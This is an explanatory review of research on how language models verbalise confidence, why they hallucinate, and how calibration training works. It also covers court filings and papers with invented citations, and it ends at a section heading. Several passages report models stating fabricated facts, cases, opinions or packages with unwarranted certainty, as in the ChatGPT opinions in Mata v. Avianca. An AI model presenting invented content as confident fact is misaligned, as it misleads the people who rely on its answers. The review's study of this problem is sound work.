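Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those introduced by "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" answers 52% of the time, but on "I'm quite sure it's" answers 92% of the time. Every published figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

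### Whether the words follow the model's uncertainty

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to score how well a model's wording fits its own confidence:

score = 1 − average |how certain each statement sounds − the model's confidence in it|

If "it was definitely 1912" sounds 95% certain and the model's confidence is 40%, the gap is 0.55. This score compares the wording with the model's confidence, not with the truth, so a model that is fully confident in a popular mistake and states it with certainty would score well.

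*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises several earlier findings. Models tend to hedge little, favouring answers that sound helpful and decisive. In one study, their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of the explanation. Another study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, which may be when people most need to know how uncertain an answer is.

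Models hedge poorly even when told to hedge. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used native speakers' judgements to convert the models' phrases into probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten attempts, then verbal hedges, then stated percentages. Some hedges suggested a confidence below 25%, which makes little sense with four options, since a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

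When the researchers removed the options, hedges had an ECE of 0.490, slightly better than the 0.537 for the probabilities of the words in the answer. Both scores are very poor. Some of the error for hedges comes from their vagueness, since a phrase that readers take to mean anything from 40% to 70% spreads over several confidence groups, but this is unlikely to account for most of such a large error.

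Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models to include a phrase of certainty or doubt in each answer. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it expressed certainty, while two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they expressed certainty or doubt. The study did not test the strongest current models, which may be better at matching their wording to their accuracy.

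### Readers of different languages

Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to give the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase could express. The ranges were wide even within one language, averaging 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to phrases meant to express very low certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to phrases meant to express high certainty.

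This doesn't prove that the readers differed, because GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases in each language, and its confident phrases in Japanese may have been weaker. The researchers also excluded people whose ratings were far from the intended level, which could have removed real differences. They excluded three of the ten Hindi speakers and no English speakers.

Rathi and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing the same people in two languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

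| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded replies | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty. But Japanese speakers were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Since people often hedge in Japanese to avoid sounding too assertive, readers may treat the hedges as politeness. Someone reading a translated answer could therefore misjudge how much doubt the original expressed.

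People also relied on plain replies such as "the answer is" even more than on strongly worded ones. Most chatbot statements are plain, so readers may take them as certain even though the wording includes no claim of certainty.

### What "wait, let me check" tells a reader

Models trained to reason voice doubt much more often, but that doubt is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, analysed 15,282 traces from 15 small open models. GPT-4o labelled each trace for behaviours such as expressing doubt or correcting an earlier step. The researchers then calculated

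lift = accuracy of traces with the behaviour − accuracy of traces without it

The final row of the table compares eight attempts at each of 250 mathematics problems by one reasoning model.

| | Doubt ("I'm not sure") | Self-correction ("wait", "actually") |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traces, reasoning models | 25–85% | 21–55% |
| Share of traces, other models | 4–28% | 3–15% |
| Lift, text questions | −13.9 points | +12.4 points |
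| Lift, questions with images | −16.1 points | +20.1 points |
| Lift on the same question | +0.6 points | +26.7 points |

Across all questions, answers were wrong somewhat more often when the trace contained words of doubt. But among attempts at the same question, those with doubt were about as accurate as those without. Doubt therefore seems mostly to be a sign that the question is hard for the model, not that the particular attempt failed. It is still a weak warning for users, who may not know how hard the question is, but the absence of doubt is not good evidence that the answer is right.

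"Wait, let me check" is a better sign if the model then corrects something. Among traces in which GPT-4o had found an error or other failure, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without. But the label required the model to revise an earlier step, so the result provides little evidence about a "wait" followed by the same claim. Readers can check whether the model redid the calculation or found new evidence. Self-correction was also less informative in larger models. On mathematics questions with images, the associated difference in accuracy fell from 30 percentage points in a model with 2 billion parameters to 6 in one with 32 billion.

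Asking a model to express more doubt can make its answers less accurate. Telling a small reasoning model to voice doubt at every step lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 80.2% on one set of mathematics problems and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another.

The best sign of a correct answer appeared to be certainty that matched the strength of the reasoning. Text answers that GPT-4o labelled as having this match were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without it. But GPT-4o had seen the correct answers, which probably influenced its labels. A reader who doesn't know the answer could not expect to judge the reasoning nearly as well.

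### Detail as a claim of certainty

An exact detail can make an answer sound certain even without a word such as "definitely". For example, "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" suggests that the writer knows the day. But this statement cannot be more likely to be true than "Einstein was born in 1879", because it is true only if the year is also right.

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) explain how models could avoid unsupported detail. For example, if a model gives several different birthdays for Einstein but always in 1879, it should answer with the year. They sampled 20 answers to each question about a famous person's birth or death, and trained four models to give the most precise date or place that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported.

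Accuracy on dates rose by between 9 and 42 percentage points. Some increase was almost inevitable, because a correct year counted as correct and is easier to get right than a day. The researchers therefore also used a score that rewards precision, which improved for all four models. A wrong date scores −1, no answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

log(1,000 ÷ years of uncertainty left) ÷ log(1,000 × 365)

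An exact day scores 1, a year about 0.54 and a decade about 0.36. If a model is certain of the year, adding the day is worthwhile only when the day is at least 77% likely to be right. Someone filling in a form that requires a full date would find the year alone much less useful.

There is less evidence on whether exact statements are wrong more often than less exact ones about different facts. In a sample of real conversations, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of replies overall, and in 60% of those on dates and times and on mathematics and numbers. But these questions often require calculation, so exactness may not be the cause of the higher rate.

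The way researchers count errors can also determine the result when they compare specific and vague claims. Under a grading rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a wrong but vague answer usually doesn't count as a hallucination. Researchers who follow this rule will find most hallucinations among specific claims, even if vague claims are wrong just as often. A specific claim, such as the date of a famous event, may well be more reliable than a vague statement about an obscure event.

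*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that could not be met as written. When a request involved a JavaScript package that didn't exist, the models made something up 94% of the time. Across all the requests, the models expressed no doubt in two-thirds of their hallucinations, although stronger models hedged more often.

### Confidence in single claims

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so a single confidence level for the whole answer is not very useful. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim as a single factual statement that can be checked and understood on its own. Confidence in a claim can come from how often the model makes it in repeated answers, or from asking a model to assess it. *LoVeC* (2025) instead gives a confidence level for each sentence, which is easier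 to read, but a sentence can contain both a correct name and a wrong date.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims, with its confidence in each, before writing the answer. They checked the claims against retrieved evidence and trained the model to lower its confidence in wrong ones. They then trained it to make more accurate claims, without letting the reward for accuracy change the confidence figures. When they had tried to reward accuracy and calibration together, the model tended to give high confidence to everything.

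On a benchmark of general factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 and the ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the share of claims that were correct rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. So a model can attach confidence to single claims, but training it to make fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to identify.

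The following answer about Einstein shows how this might look. The confidence figures are invented for illustration.

| Claim in the answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein was a physicist | 99% | Yes |
| He was born in Ulm | 95% | Yes |
| He was born in 1879 | 97% | Yes |
| His birthday was 10 March | 30% | No, 14 March |
| He received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics | 96% | Yes |

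The average confidence is 83%, but the whole answer has at most a 30% chance of being right, because it can't be more likely to be right than the birthday is. Removing every claim with confidence below 50% would leave a correct answer that still gives the year. In practice, some errors would remain, because an AUROC of 0.667 means that a wrong claim gets higher confidence than a right one in about a third of comparisons. An invented birthday could easily be given 90% confidence.

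## Why models are confidently wrong, in theory and in training trials

The leading explanation for why a model makes up a birthday instead of answering "I don't know" has two parts. First, some false statements are very hard to avoid when a model learns facts that are rare in its training text. Second, the usual ways of scoring models then reward guessing over answering "I don't know". Training trials support much of this explanation. When researchers made the reward depend on stated confidence as well as correctness, models became much better calibrated on the kind of question they had trained on, but often remained poorly calibrated on others.

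### Facts that are rare in the training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which were all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They prove that the model would make some errors even if the collection contained no false statements, which are one obvious source of errors. The proof compares generating true statements with recognising them.

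Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The model can act as a classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The error rate of the text the model generates then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misclassified) − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

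For birthdays, the second term is tiny, because each person has only two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates text above the threshold and how often such text occurs in the training data. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. If nothing in the data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the model misclassifies close to half of the test statements, and the minimum error rate approaches 100%.

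In practice, a collection contains some birthdays many times, some once and others never. For facts with no pattern to them, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, though not necessarily the ones that appear once. The share matters because, by an estimate Alan Turing devised, the proportion of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. A collection with many birthdays that appear once is therefore probably missing many others, which the model can only guess. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

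The theorem explains why the model gets the date wrong, but not why it sounds certain. A model could be choosing almost evenly among 365 dates and still write "he was born on 3 July", probably because it learned to write from people who usually know the birthdays they write down.

Other errors have different causes. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Writing out the steps can fix a counting mistake like this, but not an error about a date the model never learned.

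### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the most popular benchmarks work against this goal. Nine of the ten they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points, a model with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score from answering of

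*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *k*) − *k*

This is above zero only when *p* is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*), the same threshold as in the earlier comparison of cautious and less cautious models. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6, and one with an 80% chance has an expected score of +0.2. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

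*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, proposes stating the scoring rule in each question. The researchers tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. With rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although answering was worthwhile only with a better than 75% chance of being right. With a penalty of 9, it means that more than a tenth were wrong.

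They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer aiming for the highest accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models. The paper reports that it also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but the model then followed a different procedure, picking the better of its two answers and never declining.

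### Objections to the guessing argument

Some experts think hallucination is intrinsic to language models, according to Futurism's *Lies Generator*. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". But that program has a clear boundary between what it has stored and what it hasn't, which a language model lacks, so the example doesn't show that a general chatbot could avoid false statements and stay useful.

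The theorem concerns the calibration of the probabilities with which a model generates text, so it does not imply that a model must make things up for its stated confidence to match its accuracy. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday would be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would use that phrase far more often than its training text does, but its stated confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly.

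The argument is weaker on how benchmarks affect models' behaviour. Benchmark scores are not usually the reward in training, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists other sources of overconfidence, including training on human approval that rewards confident replies whether or not they are right. Kalai and colleagues answer that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so the scores shape models indirectly. They also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But that training relied on human preferences, so the charts can't show how much of the decline came from penalising "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala (2025) blames that penalty for destroying calibration, which is a stronger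 claim than this evidence supports.

Models now hallucinate less, even though most benchmarks still rank them by accuracy alone. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5. Developers can therefore teach models to decline to answer despite these rankings, but the rankings make the change look like a step backwards. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined.

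Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing. A well-chosen penalty for wrong answers can help only if the model can usefully estimate its chance of being right.

### A reward for honest confidence

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains a model to decline to answer when its confidence is below a single threshold, but a film fan and a nurse need different thresholds. A reliable confidence figure would let each of them apply their own. Researchers can train a model to give one by using the Brier score, which penalises the gap between the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was correct.

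If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². As explained earlier, this is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. This depends on squaring the errors. If the loss were the distance between confidence and outcome, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected loss of 0.48 when the model stated 60% and 0.40 when it stated 100%, so the model would do better by exaggerating.

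Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this loss with the usual reward for correctness:

reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows what a model earns at three levels of confidence.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, any confidence | 1 | 0 |
| New reward, 95% confidence | 0.9975 | −0.9025 |
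| New reward, 50% confidence | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| New reward, 5% confidence | 0.0975 | −0.0025 |

The reward must include correctness, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. When the reward covers both correctness and calibration, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

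Some other scoring rules that reward honesty would fail here. One is the logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit on its penalty for confident mistakes. If it replaced the squared term, the expected reward would be negative for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The model would then score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns a reward of zero.

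Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in two experiments. One used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The other experiment used mathematics problems. The table compares ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, with training that uses the new reward.

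| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, ordinary | ECE, new | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, new | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 52.5% | 50.9% |

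After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 also fits this. On the subjects the model trained on, ECE fell because accuracy rose. ECE rose only on the other datasets, from 0.40 to 0.46 and from 0.45 to 0.49, so Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary training harms calibration is true only of those datasets.

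The new reward did not reduce accuracy much, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar kinds of question is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. Their model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

They then tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from having the model discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write such a passage lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.09 without the passage. A thoughtful passage about uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the stated confidence is reliable.

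### Better estimates inside the model

These results raise the question of whether training gives a model new information about its own accuracy or only teaches it to report information it already has. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found an early sign that models already have some of this information. They asked models to label answers true or false and used the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. But in 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that after preference training, models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though it was still too high.

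Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about a model's accuracy in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers had a model answer each question 50 times to measure its accuracy on that question, then looked for a weighted sum of the numbers that predicted this accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best sum had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

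A different weighted sum predicted the confidence the model would state. Treated as directions in space, the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. This does not establish that the two sums are unrelated. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and two differently weighted sums can still rise and fall together if the underlying numbers do.

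Miao and Ungar's later intervention is better evidence. They used the first sum to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem, then adjusted the model's activity along the confidence direction until its stated confidence was close to that estimate.

| | ECE before | ECE after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
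| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, which doesn't quite match its own figures. The figures all come from MATH, a set of competition problems. The models stated their confidence without solving the problem, and the researchers averaged it over 50 attempts, so the figures describe confidence in a question rather than in a particular answer.

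Miao and Ungar conclude that models already contain the information but fail to report it. That may be partly right, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find the first sum. That sum may only have picked out the types of problem that a model tends to get wrong. Users of commercial chatbots could not apply the method, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

The researchers also report that reasoning contaminates confidence. When the prompt asked for a confidence level and a solution together, the directions for confidence and accuracy went from weakly aligned to strongly opposed. But that prompt asked for the confidence first, and they measured the model's activity before it had written anything, so the change must have come from the wording of the prompt. It isn't evidence that a long reasoning trace distorts the confidence figure at the end.

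### Teaching a model to state low confidence

A model can't easily learn when to state low confidence if it almost never does so, and several trials in 2026 ran into this problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models were usually very confident even when they were wrong.

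In reinforcement learning, a model tries various outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For a given level of confidence, Wang and colleagues show that

push towards that level = chance of trying it × (its expected reward − average reward)

If the right confidence for a hard problem is 30% and the model states it only once in a thousand attempts, training moves the model very little toward that figure, however good the reward is. When Qwen3-8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

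Their remedy is to train the model on examples first. The researchers collect 50 attempts at each question. For each attempt, they set the target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that attempt's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, a right attempt gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. They choose equal numbers of examples for each target, so that low targets are as common as high ones. The model learns only the confidence from wrong attempts, not the faulty reasoning.

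With this preparation, the same reward produced an ECE of 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics, and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on other subjects. Wang and colleagues say that without the preparation, the reward only lowers average confidence and doesn't help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results for mathematics contradict this, since the reward alone raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, and adding the preparation raised it to 0.86.

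A smaller trial failed because its training data lacked low-confidence examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to state its confidence more accurately. The model originally stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Cacioli had it answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false facts.

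This lowered the model's AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the best strategy the model could learn was to output 95% every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 when the targets were shuffled among the questions, so the improvement depended on having the right targets. But this second attempt wasn't part of the registered plan, and accuracy again fell by more than seven points. The model also gave only two confidence figures, 95% and 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated 95% and 22.3% of those it rated 5%, so both were about 17 or 18 points too extreme. A user could still have used them to choose which answers to check.

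*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asked the model for its confidence both before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model can only judge the question, so the researchers trained the first estimate to match the share of attempts at that question that succeed. After reasoning, it can also consider its answer, so they trained the second estimate on whether that answer was right. Here too, the first estimate collapsed to a handful of values unless the researchers trained it alone for a while.

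On mathematics, the second figure had an ECE of 0.028 in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used a single figure. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECE was 0.022, but a competing method reached 0.023 with an AUROC of 0.508. That method had apparently learned to state nearly the same confidence for every answer, which looks well calibrated but is useless for finding mistakes. The researchers used the same mathematics questions to choose which version of each model to report, so all these figures probably look slightly better than they should.

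Swapping the two training targets made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics, but it raised both models' ECE on all three other datasets. This supports the idea that the two figures should measure different things. The reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only slightly on these datasets, raising it by an average of 5 points when the answer was right and lowering it by an average of 4 when it was wrong.

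SimpleQA was much harder for these models, which answered only about 5% of its questions correctly. CALIBER's ECE was 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one, far better than the 0.789 and 0.942 after ordinary training. But it still suggests an average stated confidence of at least 35% for answers that were nearly always wrong. Training on mathematics seems to give only limited help with calibration on rare facts, where a warning would be most useful.

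### Agreement among repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. This requires no special training or access to the model's internals. It works well for the kind of confabulation described in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, in which a model that lacks the knowledge to answer gives arbitrary, incompatible answers. For example, each of Kalai's three birthdays looked like a fact, but anyone who saw all three would know not to trust them.

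Damani and colleagues combined agreement among answers with stated confidence. They sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence in it. This produced more accurate final answers than a simple majority vote.

Agreement measures how strongly a model favours an answer, and a model can strongly favour a wrong one. It may have learned a popular misconception, or it may misread an ambiguous question the same way every time. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of attempts, two attempts will agree on it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the two-answer safeguard would usually accept it. If the model gets another question right in 60% of attempts and its mistakes vary, two attempts will agree on the right answer only 36% of the time, so the safeguard would reject this right answer more often than the earlier wrong one.

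Cacioli reports a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999 for what the paper calls self-consistency. But this measure counts how many of the ten answers match the answer key, which a user doesn't have, not how many match each other. Ten identical wrong answers therefore score zero, though they would get the highest possible score for agreement. The model was wrong in all ten attempts on 36.5% of the questions, but the paper doesn't report how often it repeated the same wrong answer.

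A model trained to match its stated confidence to how often its answers agree would learn to state high confidence in its consistent mistakes. The trials described above used answer keys, so they gave those mistakes low confidence targets. Asking a chatbot again in a new conversation is still an easy test. If the answers conflict, that is a good reason to look the fact up, but they may also match only because the model makes the same mistake each time.

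## Reports and surveys from actual use

Researchers running an experiment know which answers are wrong, but in ordinary use a wrong answer often goes unnoticed until somebody looks the fact up. Most of the evidence from ordinary use therefore concerns claims that are easy to look up, especially references to court cases and research papers. It clearly shows that people pass on details a model made up, including people whose work requires them to check, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do so.

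### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known example is the 2023 ruling in Mata v. Avianca, which Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, summarises in the online database *AI Hallucination Cases*. Two lawyers in New York were trying to stop a court from dismissing a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. They had trouble finding federal rulings through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, such as Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, with invented quotations.

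When the other side and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated the copies too, and they contained more false citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

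The copies couldn't verify the citations because both came from the same source. A model that can make up a case name can also make up an opinion to go with it, and the opinion may be more convincing because it contains more detail.

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material. Most cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

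Professionals still make the same mistake. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from an insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI response to an internet search.

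### Invented references in research papers

Researchers who audit whole collections of papers can calculate the rate of invented references because they know how many references they searched, whereas courts come across invented cases one at a time.

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It flagged 100 references as probably invented, in 53 papers (about 1% of those scanned). *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted these references by type and noted that three to five experts had reviewed each paper. One reference in an accepted paper listed its author as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Authors may have added some of the references after review, but GPTZero also found more than 50 invented references in papers still under review for the 2026 ICLR conference. Reviewers had given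 some of those papers 8 out of 10.

Audits of other conferences suggest that invented references are becoming more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

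In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues. An average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid reference between 2020 and 2024, rising to 1.61% in 2025. Part of the earlier period came before ChatGPT, so people produced some untraceable references without it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to allow for those older errors. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in several databases. Some real references always fail such a search because of a misprint or a gap in the index. The researchers therefore measured how far the failures had risen above their earlier level:

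estimated share invented = share of titles not found now − share not found before chatbots

These archives gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. The method can't identify which references are invented. It also assumes nothing else made references harder to find after 2022. But the share of titles not found had been stable until then, and it rose most in fields where papers contained more signs of AI-assisted writing.

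A search error can easily make a real reference look invented. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the figure at 0.14%. The first audit had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters broke valid identifiers. None of the 939 references it had counted as phantoms turned out to be invented. It had also failed to extract any references from 16 of the papers, which contained 9 of the 13 invented references that the second audit found.

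| Audit | Collection | Share of references invented or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Qiu and colleagues | AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | 0.03% (739 of 2.2 million) |
| İlter | 50 surveys of language models | 0.14% (13 of 9,012) |
| Zhao and colleagues | bioRxiv, biology preprints, August 2025 | 0.21% |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, journal articles, August 2025 | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints, August 2025 | 0.39% |
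| Zhao and colleagues | SSRN, social science and law preprints, August 2025 | 1.91% |

The first two audits confirmed their cases by hand and the others are statistical estimates, so the differences between rows may reflect the methods as much as the fields. All the rates are small, but a paper has dozens of references. At 0.39% per reference, a paper with 40 references would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one invented reference if these were spread evenly. They are spread somewhat less evenly, since İlter found 11 of the 13 invented references in two papers, although Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers with only a few each.

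A paper with a single invented reference may have relied on AI heavily. A model usually produces a mixture of real and invented references, so the author may have taken many of the real ones from it too. Ansari, however, treats one or two invented references as a sign of minimal AI use.

### Why an invented reference passes a reading

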